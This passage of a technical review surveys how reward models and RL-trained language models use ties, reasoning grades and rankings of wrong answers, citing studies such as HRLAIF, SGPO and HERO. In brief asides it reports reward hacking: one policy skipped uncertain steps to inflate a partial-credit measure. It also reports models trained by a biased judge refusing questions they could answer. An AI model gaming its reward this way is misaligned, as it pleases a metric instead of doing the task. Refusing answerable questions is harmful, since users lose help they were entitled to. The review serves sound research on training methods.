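| Davidson | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

The first row is closest to HRLAIF's situation because training left out the near-equal pairs. The gaps on tied pairs average about zero, but they vary even more widely than the gaps on clear pairs. The model gave most tied pairs a preference probability close to 0 or 1. A larger overall scale doesn't explain this, because the typical gap on a tied pair is well above the average gap on a clear one when training uses only clear pairs, but under half that average with the Rao–Kupper loss.

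The tighter grouping made clear pairs harder to classify. When Chen and colleagues used the scores to sort pairs into wins and ties by the Rao–Kupper rule, the tie-aware model correctly identified 71.7% of ties, compared with 33.1% for the model trained only on clear pairs. But it got 74.5% of the clear pairs right, compared with 87.1% for the other model.

Giving the tied pairs a winner made translations and summaries worse, as developers who discard such pairs would expect. The tie-aware losses avoided this and reached about the same quality as training on clear pairs alone, while keeping the policy closer to its starting point. This makes sense, because training on a tie encourages the policy to keep the relative probabilities of the two responses as they were.

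Liu et al. had two open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, mark ties in a set of over 160,000 human comparisons. Llama marked 847 ties and Qwen marked 3,553, so what counts as a tie evidently depends a lot on the labeller. As the share of ties in the data rose, policies trained with the tie-aware loss won more often against policies trained with ordinary DPO. But ordinary DPO used the same tied pairs with one response labelled the winner, so the comparison shows that labelling a pair as a tie is better than forcing a choice, not that it's better than leaving the pair out.

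Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, a paper from the Chinese company Meituan, come closer to testing that. They built training sets of 20,000 pairs with 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% ties, and compared DPO with a Rao–Kupper version in which α was 0.5. The figures below are for Mistral-7B, averaged over six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning:

| Share of ties | DPO | Rao–Kupper version |
|---|---|---|
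| 0% | 66.24 | 71.02 |
| 10% | 70.58 | 71.06 |
| 20% | 70.78 | 71.17 |
| 30% | 65.57 | 67.37 |

The new loss beats DPO in every row, and its lead is largest in the first, which has no ties. So most of the improvement must come from the threshold, which requires a larger gap on clear pairs. Adding ties raised the new loss's score by at most 0.15 points, and at 30% ties the score fell. With Llama 3 8B, scores barely changed, from 70.86 to 71.13.

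Adding ties had mixed effects on accuracy on held-out comparisons. With the Rao–Kupper version, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 76.4% on AI-labelled data but rose from 76.8% to 78.5% on human-labelled data. This may be because people's ties carry more information than two AI scores that happen to match, but a single pair of results is weak evidence for this. Guo and colleagues left reward models to future work.

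#### Reward models

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024), an early test on reward models themselves, reports that mixing some tied pairs into the training data helped.

In the fullest successor, *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on human comparisons with seven levels, from "significantly worse" through "approximately equal" to "significantly better". Their model learns the thresholds between levels from the data. With a single threshold on each side of zero, it would be the Rao–Kupper model.

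They also prove that if the model fits every label, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss further, so training has no natural end point. They add a penalty on large thresholds to prevent this. HRLAIF's clipping serves a similar purpose but is cruder.

Their reward model made 282 errors on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 433 for a plain Bradley–Terry model. When it preferred the wrong response, it scored that response higher by an average of 0.50, instead of 3.83. Part of this reduction may come from the penalty on thresholds, which tends to shrink all the scores. The gains come from using degrees of preference as well as ties. On the maths part of another benchmark, RM-Bench, every method they tested still scored only between 50% and 59%, where guessing would give 50%.

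Their middle level covers pairs the annotator finds roughly equal and pairs the annotator is unsure about. That may be harmless for chat, but for HRLAIF it would put the pair B and C in the same class as the pair D and E, and pull the scores within each pair closer together.

The same problem occurs outside text. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated video, finds that the Bradley–Terry loss often produces sizeable reward gaps between tied videos, while a version of the loss that accounts for ties clusters those gaps near zero.

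### Testing whether equal answers score alike

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, include a direct test of ties. Its Ties subset has 102 prompts with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model has to do two things:

- score every right answer above every wrong one
- leave a bigger gap between right and wrong answers than between the best- and worst-scoring right ones

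Suppose a model gives the right answers "red" and "violet" scores of 5 and 4, and the wrong answer "brown" a score of 1. The right answers are one point apart and the wrong one is three points below violet, so the model passes both parts. If the scores are 9, 4 and 3, both right answers still beat the wrong one, but the gap between red and violet is larger than the gap between violet and brown. A policy trained on those scores would learn to answer "red" every time.

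Ordinary Bradley–Terry models can do well on this test. Malik and colleagues trained one from Llama 3.1 70B that scored 88.3 out of 100. A smaller one, from Qwen 2.5 7B, scored 62.4 when trained on one preference dataset, 56.0 on another, and 87.6 on both together. So a reward model can learn to treat equal answers alike without a tie loss, given enough varied data or a strong enough base model. But this isn't guaranteed, as their best 8B models built on Tulu 3, another open model, reached only 60.6 to 64.0.

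This result is more encouraging than the scattered gaps that Chen and colleagues found. The two results probably differ because the tasks do. "Red" and "violet" are very similar answers, while two translations, or two solutions to a maths problem, differ in length, wording and layout.

The Ties subset also compares only right answers with each other, such as B and C, so a model could get full marks and still score D far from E. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves the subset out because the paper tests whether judges can find the one good response among four, and Ties doesn't fit that format.

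Developers could easily build a similar test for wrong answers from HRLAIF's own data. For each prompt with several wrong responses, they could compare the spread of the reward model's scores among those responses with the gap between the scores of wrong and right ones. They could then check how much of that spread can be predicted from response length alone.

### How much each prompt teaches

With nine responses, *k* of them right, there are k(9 − k) right-against-wrong pairs and at most k(k − 1)/2 pairs ordered by their reasoning. Together that makes at most

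k(17 − k)/2 labelled pairs out of 36.

A prompt with nine responses, one of them right, therefore gives only eight comparisons. A second right response adds at most seven more. A ninth right response adds none, because it only turns eight answer-based comparisons into reasoning-based ones.

Batches of five further reduce the training signal from the hardest prompts. If one of a prompt's nine responses is right and five are chosen at random, 44% of batches will contain only wrong responses and produce no loss.

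The same pattern holds in percentages for any number of responses. If each is right with probability *p*, independently, the expected shares of pairs are 2p(1 − p), p² and (1 − p)²:

| Chance that a response is right | Decided by the answer | Left to the reasoning grades | Unordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 1% | 81% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 18% | 81% | 1% |

Reasoning grades should be most useful on problems of medium difficulty. In school maths, where 3.5% of right answers had flawed reasoning, only about 7% of pairs of right responses contain one with flawed reasoning and one with sound reasoning. In the other 93%, any preference the labeller records is either a mistake or about something other than whether the reasoning is valid. On olympiad problems, about half of right answers had flawed reasoning, so half of such pairs would be informative, but there are very few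 of them if right answers are scarce.

Pairs of right responses ordered by their reasoning can also have a disproportionate influence on the reward model. Suppose five of nine responses are right, and the model already scores them equally, three points above every wrong one. The 20 right-against-wrong pairs have a gradient of about 0.05 each, or 0.95 in total, while the 10 reasoning pairs have a gradient of 0.5 each, or 5 in total. So once the model has learned to recognise right answers, most of the remaining gradient comes from the labeller's judgement of the reasoning. These gradients will partly cancel if the labels are mostly noise, but will add up if the labeller has a consistent preference, such as for longer explanations.

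### What still limits the scores of wrong answers

Training compares D and E with A, the sound solution, but never with each other. Suppose A scores 3, D scores 2 and E scores −1. Training lowers a wrong response's score in proportion to one minus the probability that A beats it, which is 0.27 for D and 0.018 for E. D's score therefore falls about 15 times as fast as E's, and the gap between them shrinks.

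The effect fades before the two scores become equal. If D is 5 points below A and E is 8 below, the pushes on them are 0.007 and 0.0003, too small to change the 3-point gap much. The right answers put an upper limit on the scores of wrong ones, but the loss sets no lower limit. When every response to a prompt is wrong, there is no upper limit either.

The rest depends on what the reward model learns from other comparisons, since the same weights score every response. Some of what it learns may help it order D and E. D contains the correct line "25 × 0.15 = 3.75", which also appears in A. E contains the incorrect line "25 × 0.15 = 3.25", which also appears in C and is why C loses to A. A reward model that learned to recognise this error from the comparison of A and C would score D above E, as most teachers would, although no label ranked the two.

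The reward model could learn the opposite from other comparisons. HRLAIF still uses basic labelling for open questions, where a more detailed response is often better. If the reward model learns from those prompts to score detail higher, it may do the same with two wrong solutions and prefer the one with more steps. That matters little when there is a right answer to compare, because both wrong solutions will score low anyway. It matters much more on problems the policy can't yet solve, because nearly everything the policy writes is wrong and it can learn only from differences between wrong answers.

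## Whether wrong answers should be ranked

HRLAIF never ranks one wrong response above another. Li and colleagues call this choice conservative, and the only reason they give is that their labeller would struggle to rank wrong responses sensibly. But developers routinely train on imperfect labels, so doubts about the labeller aren't enough to settle the matter. Leaving wrong answers unranked makes sense if labellers can't rank them reliably, unreliable labels do more harm than missing ones, and little useful information is lost.

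Some wrong responses are plainly better than others. *CAPO* compares the response mentioned earlier, which showed an understanding of the problem but was off by one in its final answer, with another wrong response that used an irrelevant method from the start. Most teachers would easily rank the first higher.

### Can a labeller rank wrong answers?

Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, tested this directly. They had Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o answer each question ten times, threw out the right answers, and asked the same three models which of the remaining answers were less wrong. To check the labels, they chose tasks where they could measure how wrong an answer is:

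| Task | What the model does | Measure of how nearly right an answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Crosswords | Fills three blanks so that a set of facts holds | Share of blanks filled correctly |
| NLGraph | Finds the shortest path between two points in a network | How close the path's length is to the shortest |
| Bio Generation | Writes a biography of a named person | Share of claims that Wikipedia passages support |
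| COM² | Answers a multiple-choice commonsense question | Plausibility score from another model |

For paths, the scale runs from 1 for the shortest to 0 for the longest. If those lengths are 5 and 15, a path of length 8 scores 0.7 and one of length 11 scores 0.4.

Yao and colleagues tried several ways of getting a preference. One was to ask a model to compare two answers, either accepting every verdict or keeping only those that stayed the same when the answers swapped places. Another was to have the model score each answer from 0 to 5 and keep only the pairs with the widest gaps. These are the shares of preferences that matched the measures above:

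| Method | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, every verdict | 49.6% | 49.4% | 56.2% |
| Comparison, consistent verdicts only | 53.3% | 53.6% | 62.4% |
| Scores, widest half of gaps | 54.6% | 54.7% | 64.1% |
| Scores, widest tenth of gaps | 55.8% | 59.0% | 70.9% |

HRLAIF's labeller was GPT-3.5, whose unfiltered comparisons were no better than chance, so Li and colleagues were right not to trust it to rank wrong answers. GPT-4o was clearly better than chance, but only became fairly reliable when it could skip nine pairs in ten. Simpler methods also did poorly. Preferring the longer answer was right slightly less than half the time, and preferring the answer that came up more often in repeated sampling was right about 56% of the time.

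GPT-4o was also much worse at ranking its own mistakes. On Knowledge Crosswords, counting only the tenth of pairs with the widest gaps, it was right on 83.5% of pairs written by GPT-3.5 but on 40.0% of pairs it had written itself. This might be expected, because a model's own wrong answers come from questions it finds hard. Yao and colleagues found that models were generally better at ranking wrong answers on tasks where they gave more correct answers. A labeller closely related to the policy may likewise share its blind spots.

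The measures in these tests mostly concern the answer rather than the reasoning, and the two can lead to different rankings. In the haircut problem, where D and E are both wrong, E's answer of 28.25 is much closer to the correct total of 28.75 than D's 3.75, but D's reasoning is better because its multiplication is correct and E's isn't. A labeller told to pick the less wrong response needs to know whether to compare the answers or the reasoning.

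#### Newer models

No one seems to have directly repeated this experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is a test of partial credit by Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* They took six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in correct proofs to match particular deductions in the marking scheme. This gave them 48 solutions with expert grades from 0 to 7. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, with large disagreements counting more than small ones.

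Two experts agreed with each other at 0.76, while every model stayed below 0.70 even with a reference proof and the marking scheme. Without those materials, the best model reached 0.53. Some models also graded much too high, by an average of about 1.4 points for Gemini 3 Pro and more than 2 points for Kimi K2.5.

A judge that adds 1.4 points to every flawed proof still ranks those proofs in the same order, so the agreement figures may understate how well these models can rank. Ospanov and colleagues also found that models did better when they argued for each possible grade and then weighed the arguments. This method raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63.

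But judges don't seem equally generous to everyone. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) gives examples from students' work. Experts gave one solution 5 marks out of 14 because the student had checked only the first few terms of a sequence and left a term out of a sum. The AI judge identified both faults but took off too few marks. Another student earned 1 mark for a fragment of a solution, but the judge mistook it for a complete alternative method and gave nearly full marks for that part.

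In the first example, the judge found the errors but misjudged how much they mattered. That is a reason to ask a labeller where a solution first goes wrong rather than how good it is overall.

HRLAIF's labeller could not rank wrong answers. Current models can do so to some extent when they have a reference solution, although not as well as experts. Without a reference, it is still reasonable to worry that they can't.

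### Is a bad label worse than none?

It depends on whether the labeller's mistakes follow a pattern. Start with mistakes that don't. Suppose one response in each wrong pair really is better, and the labeller picks it a share *a* of the time. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the reward model's predicted probability is also *a*, which requires a score gap of

d = log(*a* / (1 − *a*)).

| Labels | Accuracy | Gap the reward model learns |
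|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, every comparison | 49.4% | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o, every comparison | 56.2% | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o, widest tenth of score gaps | 70.9% | 0.89 |

Labels that rank two wrong answers correctly only half the time pull their scores together, just as labeling them equal would. This is worse than having no labels whenever the reward model already orders the answers better than chance. Labels that are right 70% of the time still train the model to score the better answer higher, but by less than they should.

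Mistakes with a pattern are more dangerous. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, ran 814 training runs in which models learned either to answer factual questions or to say that they didn't know. When a judge wrongly rewarded a single answer, the model memorised it for that question, and its answers to other questions were unaffected. But when one judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, the model refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind. It still knew the capitals, getting 94% of them right when Yue and Vance blocked "I don't know" as a response.

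They also changed only those twelve verdicts by hand, which raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. The twelve bad labels had a large effect because they all reinforced the same rule.

The labeller might, for example, prefer longer solutions. When one response is right and the other wrong, HRLAIF's answer check determines the ranking regardless of that preference. No such check applies to two wrong responses, so every pair of them would carry the bias into training.

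*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically, for a simplified policy and a single prompt, that giving a response the wrong reward usually does little harm if the reward is still below the policy's average, because training makes that response rarer either way. On a prompt that the policy often gets right, D and E both score well below average, so swapping their scores changes little.

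This protection is missing when every response to a prompt is wrong. Unless all the responses get the same score, some score above average, and training makes those more likely.

#### What happened in training

Yao and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train Llama 3 8B on sets of 4,000 pairs of wrong answers, with one answer in each pair preferred as less wrong. Across four tasks and eight versions of the training data, the share of right answers rose by an average of 4.5 percentage points, even though this training included no right answers. The remaining wrong answers also became less wrong.

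Pairing right answers with wrong ones worked better, with an average gain of up to 13.4 points on the three tasks where the team tried it. The table shows accuracy on those tasks when answers from all three models were used in the training pairs. The wrong-over-wrong preferences came from GPT-4o's scores, using only the tenth of pairs with the widest score gaps.

| Training pairs | Knowledge Crosswords | COM² | Shortest path |
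|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 66.9% | 14.2% |
| Wrong over wrong | 56.5% | 67.7% | 30.3% |
| Right over wrong | 78.7% | 71.1% | 26.8% |
| Half of each | 71.1% | 65.5% | 30.8% |

The overall advantage of right-over-wrong pairs comes largely from Knowledge Crosswords. On the shortest-path task, where the original model was right only 14.2% of the time, training on wrong answers alone worked slightly better. The result covers only one task and one model, but it fits the idea that ranking wrong answers is most useful when right ones are scarce.

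Mixing the two kinds of pair gave the best *calibration*, meaning the model's confidence came closer to its accuracy. The best mixture reduced the average calibration error by 10.7 points. Yao and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on right-over-wrong pairs never learns to distinguish degrees of wrongness, which it needs to do to judge confidence more finely.

Surprisingly, the accuracy of the labels barely predicted the gain in right answers. When the team labelled the pairs with the true measures of wrongness, the share of right answers rose by 4 to 5 points. It rose by 6 to 7 points when they used GPT-4o's scores and kept only the pairs with the widest gaps, although nearly 30% of those labels were wrong.

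Part of the explanation may be that the model learns more from pairs with wide gaps. The true measures also labelled close pairs, in which one answer is only slightly better than the other. Some of the benefit may also come from further training on the same kind of question rather than from the ranking. All the labelling methods in this comparison were better than chance overall, so the result doesn't show whether labels as poor as GPT-3.5's unfiltered ones would help.

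The claim that bad labels do more harm than missing ones therefore holds for labels at chance accuracy and for labels with a consistent bias. It does not hold for noisy labels that are mostly right, which helped in this experiment.

### How much information is lost

Most of the evidence comes from training with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a widely used method that can train a policy on checked answers without a learned reward model. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and gives each a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If every response is wrong, every reward equals the average, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

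Groups in which every response is wrong are common. Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems with 16 responses per prompt. Nearly 45% of the groups were all wrong early in training, and about 35% were at the end. Smaller groups are more likely to be all wrong. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 will be all wrong, and so will 63% of groups of nine.

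HRLAIF's reward model also gets no comparisons from a prompt whose responses are all wrong. It probably loses fewer prompts this way than you would expect from these figures, because four of the nine responses to each prompt came from other models, such as GPT-4, and were more likely to include a right answer.

Wrong responses also contain a lot of correct reasoning. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B and found that 49.9% of the steps in those with a wrong final answer were correct. But a ranking is useful only if that share differs between wrong responses to the same problem.

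Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, found that models can learn from wrong answers even by imitating them. They fine-tuned five models on maths solutions with either right or wrong final answers. The two sets of models did about equally well on maths, but those trained on wrong answers scored 12 points higher on average on general reasoning tests. Tian and colleagues credit the valid steps in the wrong solutions and the variety of their errors. However, when they had another model classify the errors, it put 2,599 of 3,660 maths solutions in a category called "evaluation system". The name suggests that many of these solutions may have been marked wrong because of faulty checking, not faulty reasoning.

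#### Partial credit for the steps before the first error

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, first released in 2025, use the valid part of a wrong response to rescue all-wrong groups. Their method is known as SGPO. A judge reads the response alongside a reference solution and finds the first error, as in the labelling methods described earlier. Let *v* be the share of steps before that error. The reward is

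- r = 1 if the final answer is right
- r = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*v* − 0.5))) if it is wrong.

The table shows a group of four wrong responses with five steps each. The last column is each response's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Under ordinary GRPO, all four would get 0.

| First error | *v* | Reward | Push on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0 | 0.007 | −0.89 |
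| Step 2 | 0.2 | 0.047 | −0.75 |
| Step 3 | 0.4 | 0.269 | 0.02 |
| Step 4 | 0.6 | 0.731 | 1.62 |

The response that gets furthest receives nearly all the reward. The formula rises most steeply around the halfway point, so responses that fail early get almost the same reward. Chen and colleagues designed it this way to reduce the effect of noisy judgements. In the haircut problem, D has one valid step out of two and gets 0.5, while E goes wrong in its first step and gets 0.007.

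They gave partial credit only in groups where every response was wrong, and only in the first three of twelve passes through the training data. A nearly right response was therefore never compared with a right one for the same prompt. The judges added at most about 2.5% to the total training time.

The team tested the method most thoroughly on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with four different judges. The table gives its average over nine maths benchmarks and its scores on four of them:

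| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | SGPO, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine | 62.85 | 63.72 | 64.91–66.19 |
| MATH-500 | 87.00 | 89.40 | 90.80–92.00 |
| CHMath 2024 | 73.75 | 71.04 | 73.33–77.29 |
| OlympiadBench | 49.93 | 56.00 | 53.78–55.11 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.62 | 36.68 | 35.21–40.42 |

With every judge, SGPO improved the average score but did worse than GRPO on OlympiadBench. On AIME 2025, all four versions scored below the untrained model. A Llama model of similar size also did worse with SGPO than with GRPO on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Chen and colleagues say that the method helps least when wrong responses are short, noisy or go wrong early, because they contain little valid reasoning to reward. It helps most when the model makes an isolated mistake or runs out of space before finishing a sound solution.

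The table shows each judge's best average. Over four runs, the Qwen3-235B judge averaged 64.92, compared with 65.42 in the table, and QwQ-32B averaged 64.64, compared with 64.91. That leaves a lead of about one point over the GRPO figure. QwQ-32B's average rose to 65.23 when it judged each response four times and the majority verdict was used.

A separate experiment tested more clearly what models can learn from wrong answers. The team trained two Qwen models only on groups where every response was wrong. The 32B model's score on AMC 2023 rose from 64.22 to 69.53, compared with 66.87 for training on right answers alone. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 17.08 to 20.42. MATH-500 scores hardly changed.

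#### Ranking wrong answers without finding the error

Feng and colleagues also use all-wrong groups, but without a judge. Their method, LENS, penalizes wrong responses more when the policy was more confident in them. For example, if the policy's highest average confidence per token in an all-wrong group is 0.8, the response with that confidence gets three times the penalty of one at 0.4. On the MATH benchmark, LENS raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 54.09% to 56.63%.

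One of the labelling methods that Yao and colleagues tried does the opposite of LENS, treating the more probable of two wrong answers as the less wrong one. It ordered the answers correctly slightly more than half the time. LENS therefore improves training even though its order may have little to do with which response is better. It probably helps by encouraging exploration, since discouraging confident mistakes leads the policy to try other answers. This also makes it harder to attribute SGPO's gains entirely to its judges' skill at finding errors.

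*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to HRLAIF's setup. Its method, HERO, splits responses into right and wrong with a rule-based checker, then ranks the responses within each group with an existing reward model. It rescales the reward model's scores so that wrong responses fall in a narrow band around 0 and right ones in a narrow band around 1, which prevents any wrong response from outranking a right one. A band of ±0.05 worked best on problems with easily checked answers.

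Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 such problems and compared HERO with each of its ingredients:

| Reward | Easily checked tests | Harder-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Answer check alone | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |

They also tried ranking only the right responses or only the wrong ones, and found that ranking the wrong ones mattered more. HRLAIF, by contrast, grades only the right responses.

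This result needs careful interpretation because some responses in HERO's wrong group were right. On a set of problems with awkward answer formats, the best checker that Tao and colleagues tested recognised only 68.4% of right answers. Their figures imply that about a quarter of the responses it rejected were right. Ranking the wrong group can therefore help just by placing those responses above the ones that really are wrong. This probably matters less in the training run above, which used problems whose answers a rule can check. HRLAIF can have the same problem, since a labeller that fails to match "28 dollars and 75 cents" with 28.75 puts a correct solution among the wrong ones.

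#### An argument against partial credit

Shang and colleagues show that rewarding partly correct responses can slow a policy down. In the simplest version of their model, training pushes a response up or down in proportion to

(its probability) × (its reward − the average reward).

Suppose a policy gives a fully right response 1% of the time, a partly right one 50% of the time and a bad one otherwise, and these earn rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The average reward is 0.26. Training pushes the policy toward each response in proportion to the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The push is 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074 for the right response and 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12 for the partly right one, which is about 16 times as strong. The policy learns to give partly right responses more often, and it can keep giving them for a long time. If the partly right response earns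 nothing, the average falls to 0.01, and only the right response gets a positive push.

SGPO reduces this risk by giving partial credit only in groups where every answer is wrong, but it doesn't eliminate the risk. If right answers are very rare, the policy can still spend many updates learning to produce wrong answers that earn more partial credit. The mathematical analysis by Chen and colleagues contains a similar trade-off. In a problem with two steps, each with an even chance of being right, partial credit doubles the initial push towards a correct first step but halves the push towards a correct second one. They prove that SGPO still stays ahead of GRPO at every update in this example.

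#### From policies to reward models

All of these experiments train the policy directly. None tests whether a Bradley–Terry reward model improves when trained on wrong-over-wrong pairs, so applying the results to HRLAIF is an inference.

There is good reason to be cautious about ranking wrong answers. Under GRPO, an all-wrong group gives the policy no training signal, so almost any sensible ranking is an improvement. But HRLAIF's reward model already scores every response the policy writes, including wrong ones, so the policy will follow some ranking of wrong answers whether or not anyone has labelled them. The practical question is whether labels would improve that ranking.

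HERO's results suggest that developers may be able to leave wrong answers unlabelled. Its reward model ranked wrong responses well enough to help, and Tao and colleagues note that maths reward models are mostly trained on problems with checkable answers. If theirs learned mainly by comparing right answers with wrong ones, it picked up a useful ordering of wrong answers as a by-product. Replacing it with a model ten times larger made little difference, with a small gain on easily checked problems and a small loss on a harder-to-check set. HRLAIF's reward model might order wrong answers less usefully, because it was also trained on open questions for which its labeller preferred detailed answers.

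On balance, at least for hard problems, the weakest argument for leaving wrong answers unordered is that doing so loses little information. Wrong answers differ in useful ways, and several quite different methods of using those differences improved training.

### Ranking only the clear cases

Developers could rank every right response above every wrong one, as HRLAIF does, and rank two wrong responses against each other only if the difference between them is large.

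When a reference solution is available, the labeller can find the first error in each response. With *v* again as the share of steps before that error, the rule for two wrong responses would be:

- prefer x to y if *v*(x) − *v*(y) is at least *m*
- leave the pair unordered otherwise.

With *m* set at 0.3, D beats E because their shares are 0.5 and 0. Two responses with shares of 0.5 and 0.4 would stay unordered. If *x* beats *y* and *y* beats *z* by at least *m* each, then *x* beats *z* by at least 2*m*, so the rule can't produce a cycle as long as each response has one fixed share.

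The margin also protects against small labelling errors. Suppose two ten-step responses first go wrong at steps 3 and 8, giving shares of 0.2 and 0.7. A labeller that places the errors at steps 5 and 6 would calculate shares of 0.4 and 0.5. That difference is below the margin, so the pair would go unlabelled. To reverse the preference, the labeller would have to be badly wrong about at least one of the responses.

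A share of steps is easy to inflate, though. A response could restate the question, define a percentage and announce a plan before its first mistake, and so get credit for three valid steps without making real progress. Ding and colleagues' policy exploited a similar measure by skipping uncertain steps. A better version would count how many of the reference solution's main results the response reaches before its first error. For Molly's haircut, these results are the tip and the total, so D reaches one and E reaches neither. The labeller would have to allow for other valid methods.

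Without a reference solution, developers can fall back on scores and keep only the pairs with the widest score gaps. This leaves few labels. If all nine responses to a prompt are wrong, keeping a tenth of the 36 pairs leaves three or four. GPT-4o would still have misordered about three in ten such pairs, so anyone using this approach should first check that the labeller's mistakes don't favour longer responses.

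Giving these pairs less weight in the loss would also be sensible. Otherwise, like pairs of right responses, they could dominate training once the reward model scores right answers above wrong ones. Feng and colleagues took a similar precaution by giving all-wrong groups a quarter of the usual weight.

Ranking wrong answers is hardly worth the extra labelling for problems like Molly's, since most groups of responses will include a right answer. It makes more sense for competition problems that the policy rarely solves. Those are also the problems where a labeller most needs a reference solution to find the errors.

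## How reliable the resulting reward models and policies are

In 2024, Li and colleagues tested basic and hybrid labelling by training a model on each kind of label. The models are long out of date, but the experiment compares the two methods directly.

The starting policy was Llama 2 13B, which the team had trained further on Chinese and English text and then on cleaned GPT responses. GPT-3.5 labelled nine responses to each of about 18,500 prompts, 55% of them in Chinese. The team trained one reward model on the basic labels and another on the hybrid labels, then used each to train a separate copy of the policy with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

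The two runs differed in their labels for maths and multiple choice, and the hybrid run also had 1,000 extra prompts about harmful requests. GPT-4 picked out harmful responses from the starting policy, the policy rewrote them as harmless ones, and each rewrite became the preferred response in a new pair.

### Reward-model accuracy

The team held back a fifth of the data to test the reward models. The basic model's best accuracy on its held-back labels was 85.03%, and the hybrid model's was 85.72%. These figures don't show which model is better, because each was tested on its own kind of label. They also measure only agreement with the labeller, so a reward model that perfectly copied a biased labeller would score 100%.

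If anything, the basic model's 85% accuracy is a bad sign. Basic labels matched people's choices only 58.6% of the time overall, and 78% of the time on open questions, the best category. If the labels were people's preferences with random mistakes added, even a reward model that predicted those preferences perfectly would match only about 59% of the labels. The reward model did far better, so GPT-3.5's labels must follow some regular pattern that people's choices don't. The obvious candidate is a bias toward detail.

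Testing both reward models on the same human-labelled pairs would have answered the question. The team already had people check 500 pairs from each main category, but the paper doesn't report how the reward models did on them.

### Benchmark scores

Li and colleagues tested the policies every 120 steps on four benchmarks: C-Eval and MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions in Chinese and English), GSM8K (school maths) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The average score was 47.26 before training. After 360 steps, it was 39.42 with basic labelling and 47.31 with hybrid labelling.

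Much of that eight-point difference may come from the way HumanEval grades programs. HumanEval gives the model the start of a Python function and runs whatever the model writes next. The basic policy had learned to put a sentence before its code and a description after it, so the output no longer ran, and its HumanEval score fell almost to zero. The best basic checkpoint had scored 30.48 on HumanEval, and a fall from there to zero would account for 7.6 of the 7.84 points that the four-benchmark average lost.

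Human evaluators rated 45% of the basic policy's code satisfactory, the same share as for the starting policy. The basic policy could apparently still program, but it no longer followed the instruction to write only code. This fault is a natural result of rewarding detail, but it is narrower than it appears from the average.

GSM8K scores rose somewhat during training with basic labels but didn't improve with hybrid ones, even though checking the answer ought to have helped most in maths. Li and colleagues conclude that better labels may not directly improve a particular skill but can help keep overall performance stable.

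### Human ratings

About 20 people from an outside team judged responses to 240 prompts, 20 in each of 12 categories, without knowing which model wrote each response. They compared each response with the starting policy's and marked whether it was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and helpful.

| Policy | Satisfactory responses | Rate | Win ratio against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
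| Before reinforcement learning | 151 | 62.92% | 50% |
| Basic, early | 150 | 62.50% | 51.45% |
| Basic, middle | 140 | 58.33% | 58.13% |
| Basic, late | 131 | 54.58% | 54.37% |
| Hybrid, middle | 156 | 65.00% | 56.87% |

Midway through training, the basic policy won more comparisons than the hybrid one while giving fewer satisfactory responses. For example, when asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the basic policy recited much more of the poem and added an inaccurate commentary, while the hybrid policy gave the line with a short, correct explanation. Evaluators preferred the basic policy's extra detail when it was right, but it also gave the policy more chances to be wrong.

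Hybrid labelling improved on the starting policy by only five responses. If the two sets of ratings were independent, two equally good policies would differ by more than ten responses about a third of the time. The comparison is more precise than that because the policies answered the same prompts, but the paper doesn't report how many responses got better and how many got worse.

The results by category are more informative. They show the change in the number of satisfactory responses:

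| Category | Basic against start | Hybrid against start | Hybrid against basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | −1 | +3 | +4 |
| Mathematics | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| The other nine together | −11 | 0 | +11 |

Satisfactory multiple-choice responses rose from 60% to 75%, or three more out of 20. Mathematics stayed at 25% under both methods. The other two of the five additional satisfactory responses were in safety, for which the hybrid run had extra data.

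Most of hybrid labelling's advantage over basic labelling comes from the nine other categories, such as summaries and classification, which GPT-3.5 labelled the same way in both runs. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the benefit generalises. That is plausible, because one reward model scores every kind of prompt, and training it to put correctness above detail on maths may reduce the weight it gives to detail elsewhere. But each method was run only once, so ordinary variation between runs could also explain some of the advantage.

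### What the experiment didn't isolate

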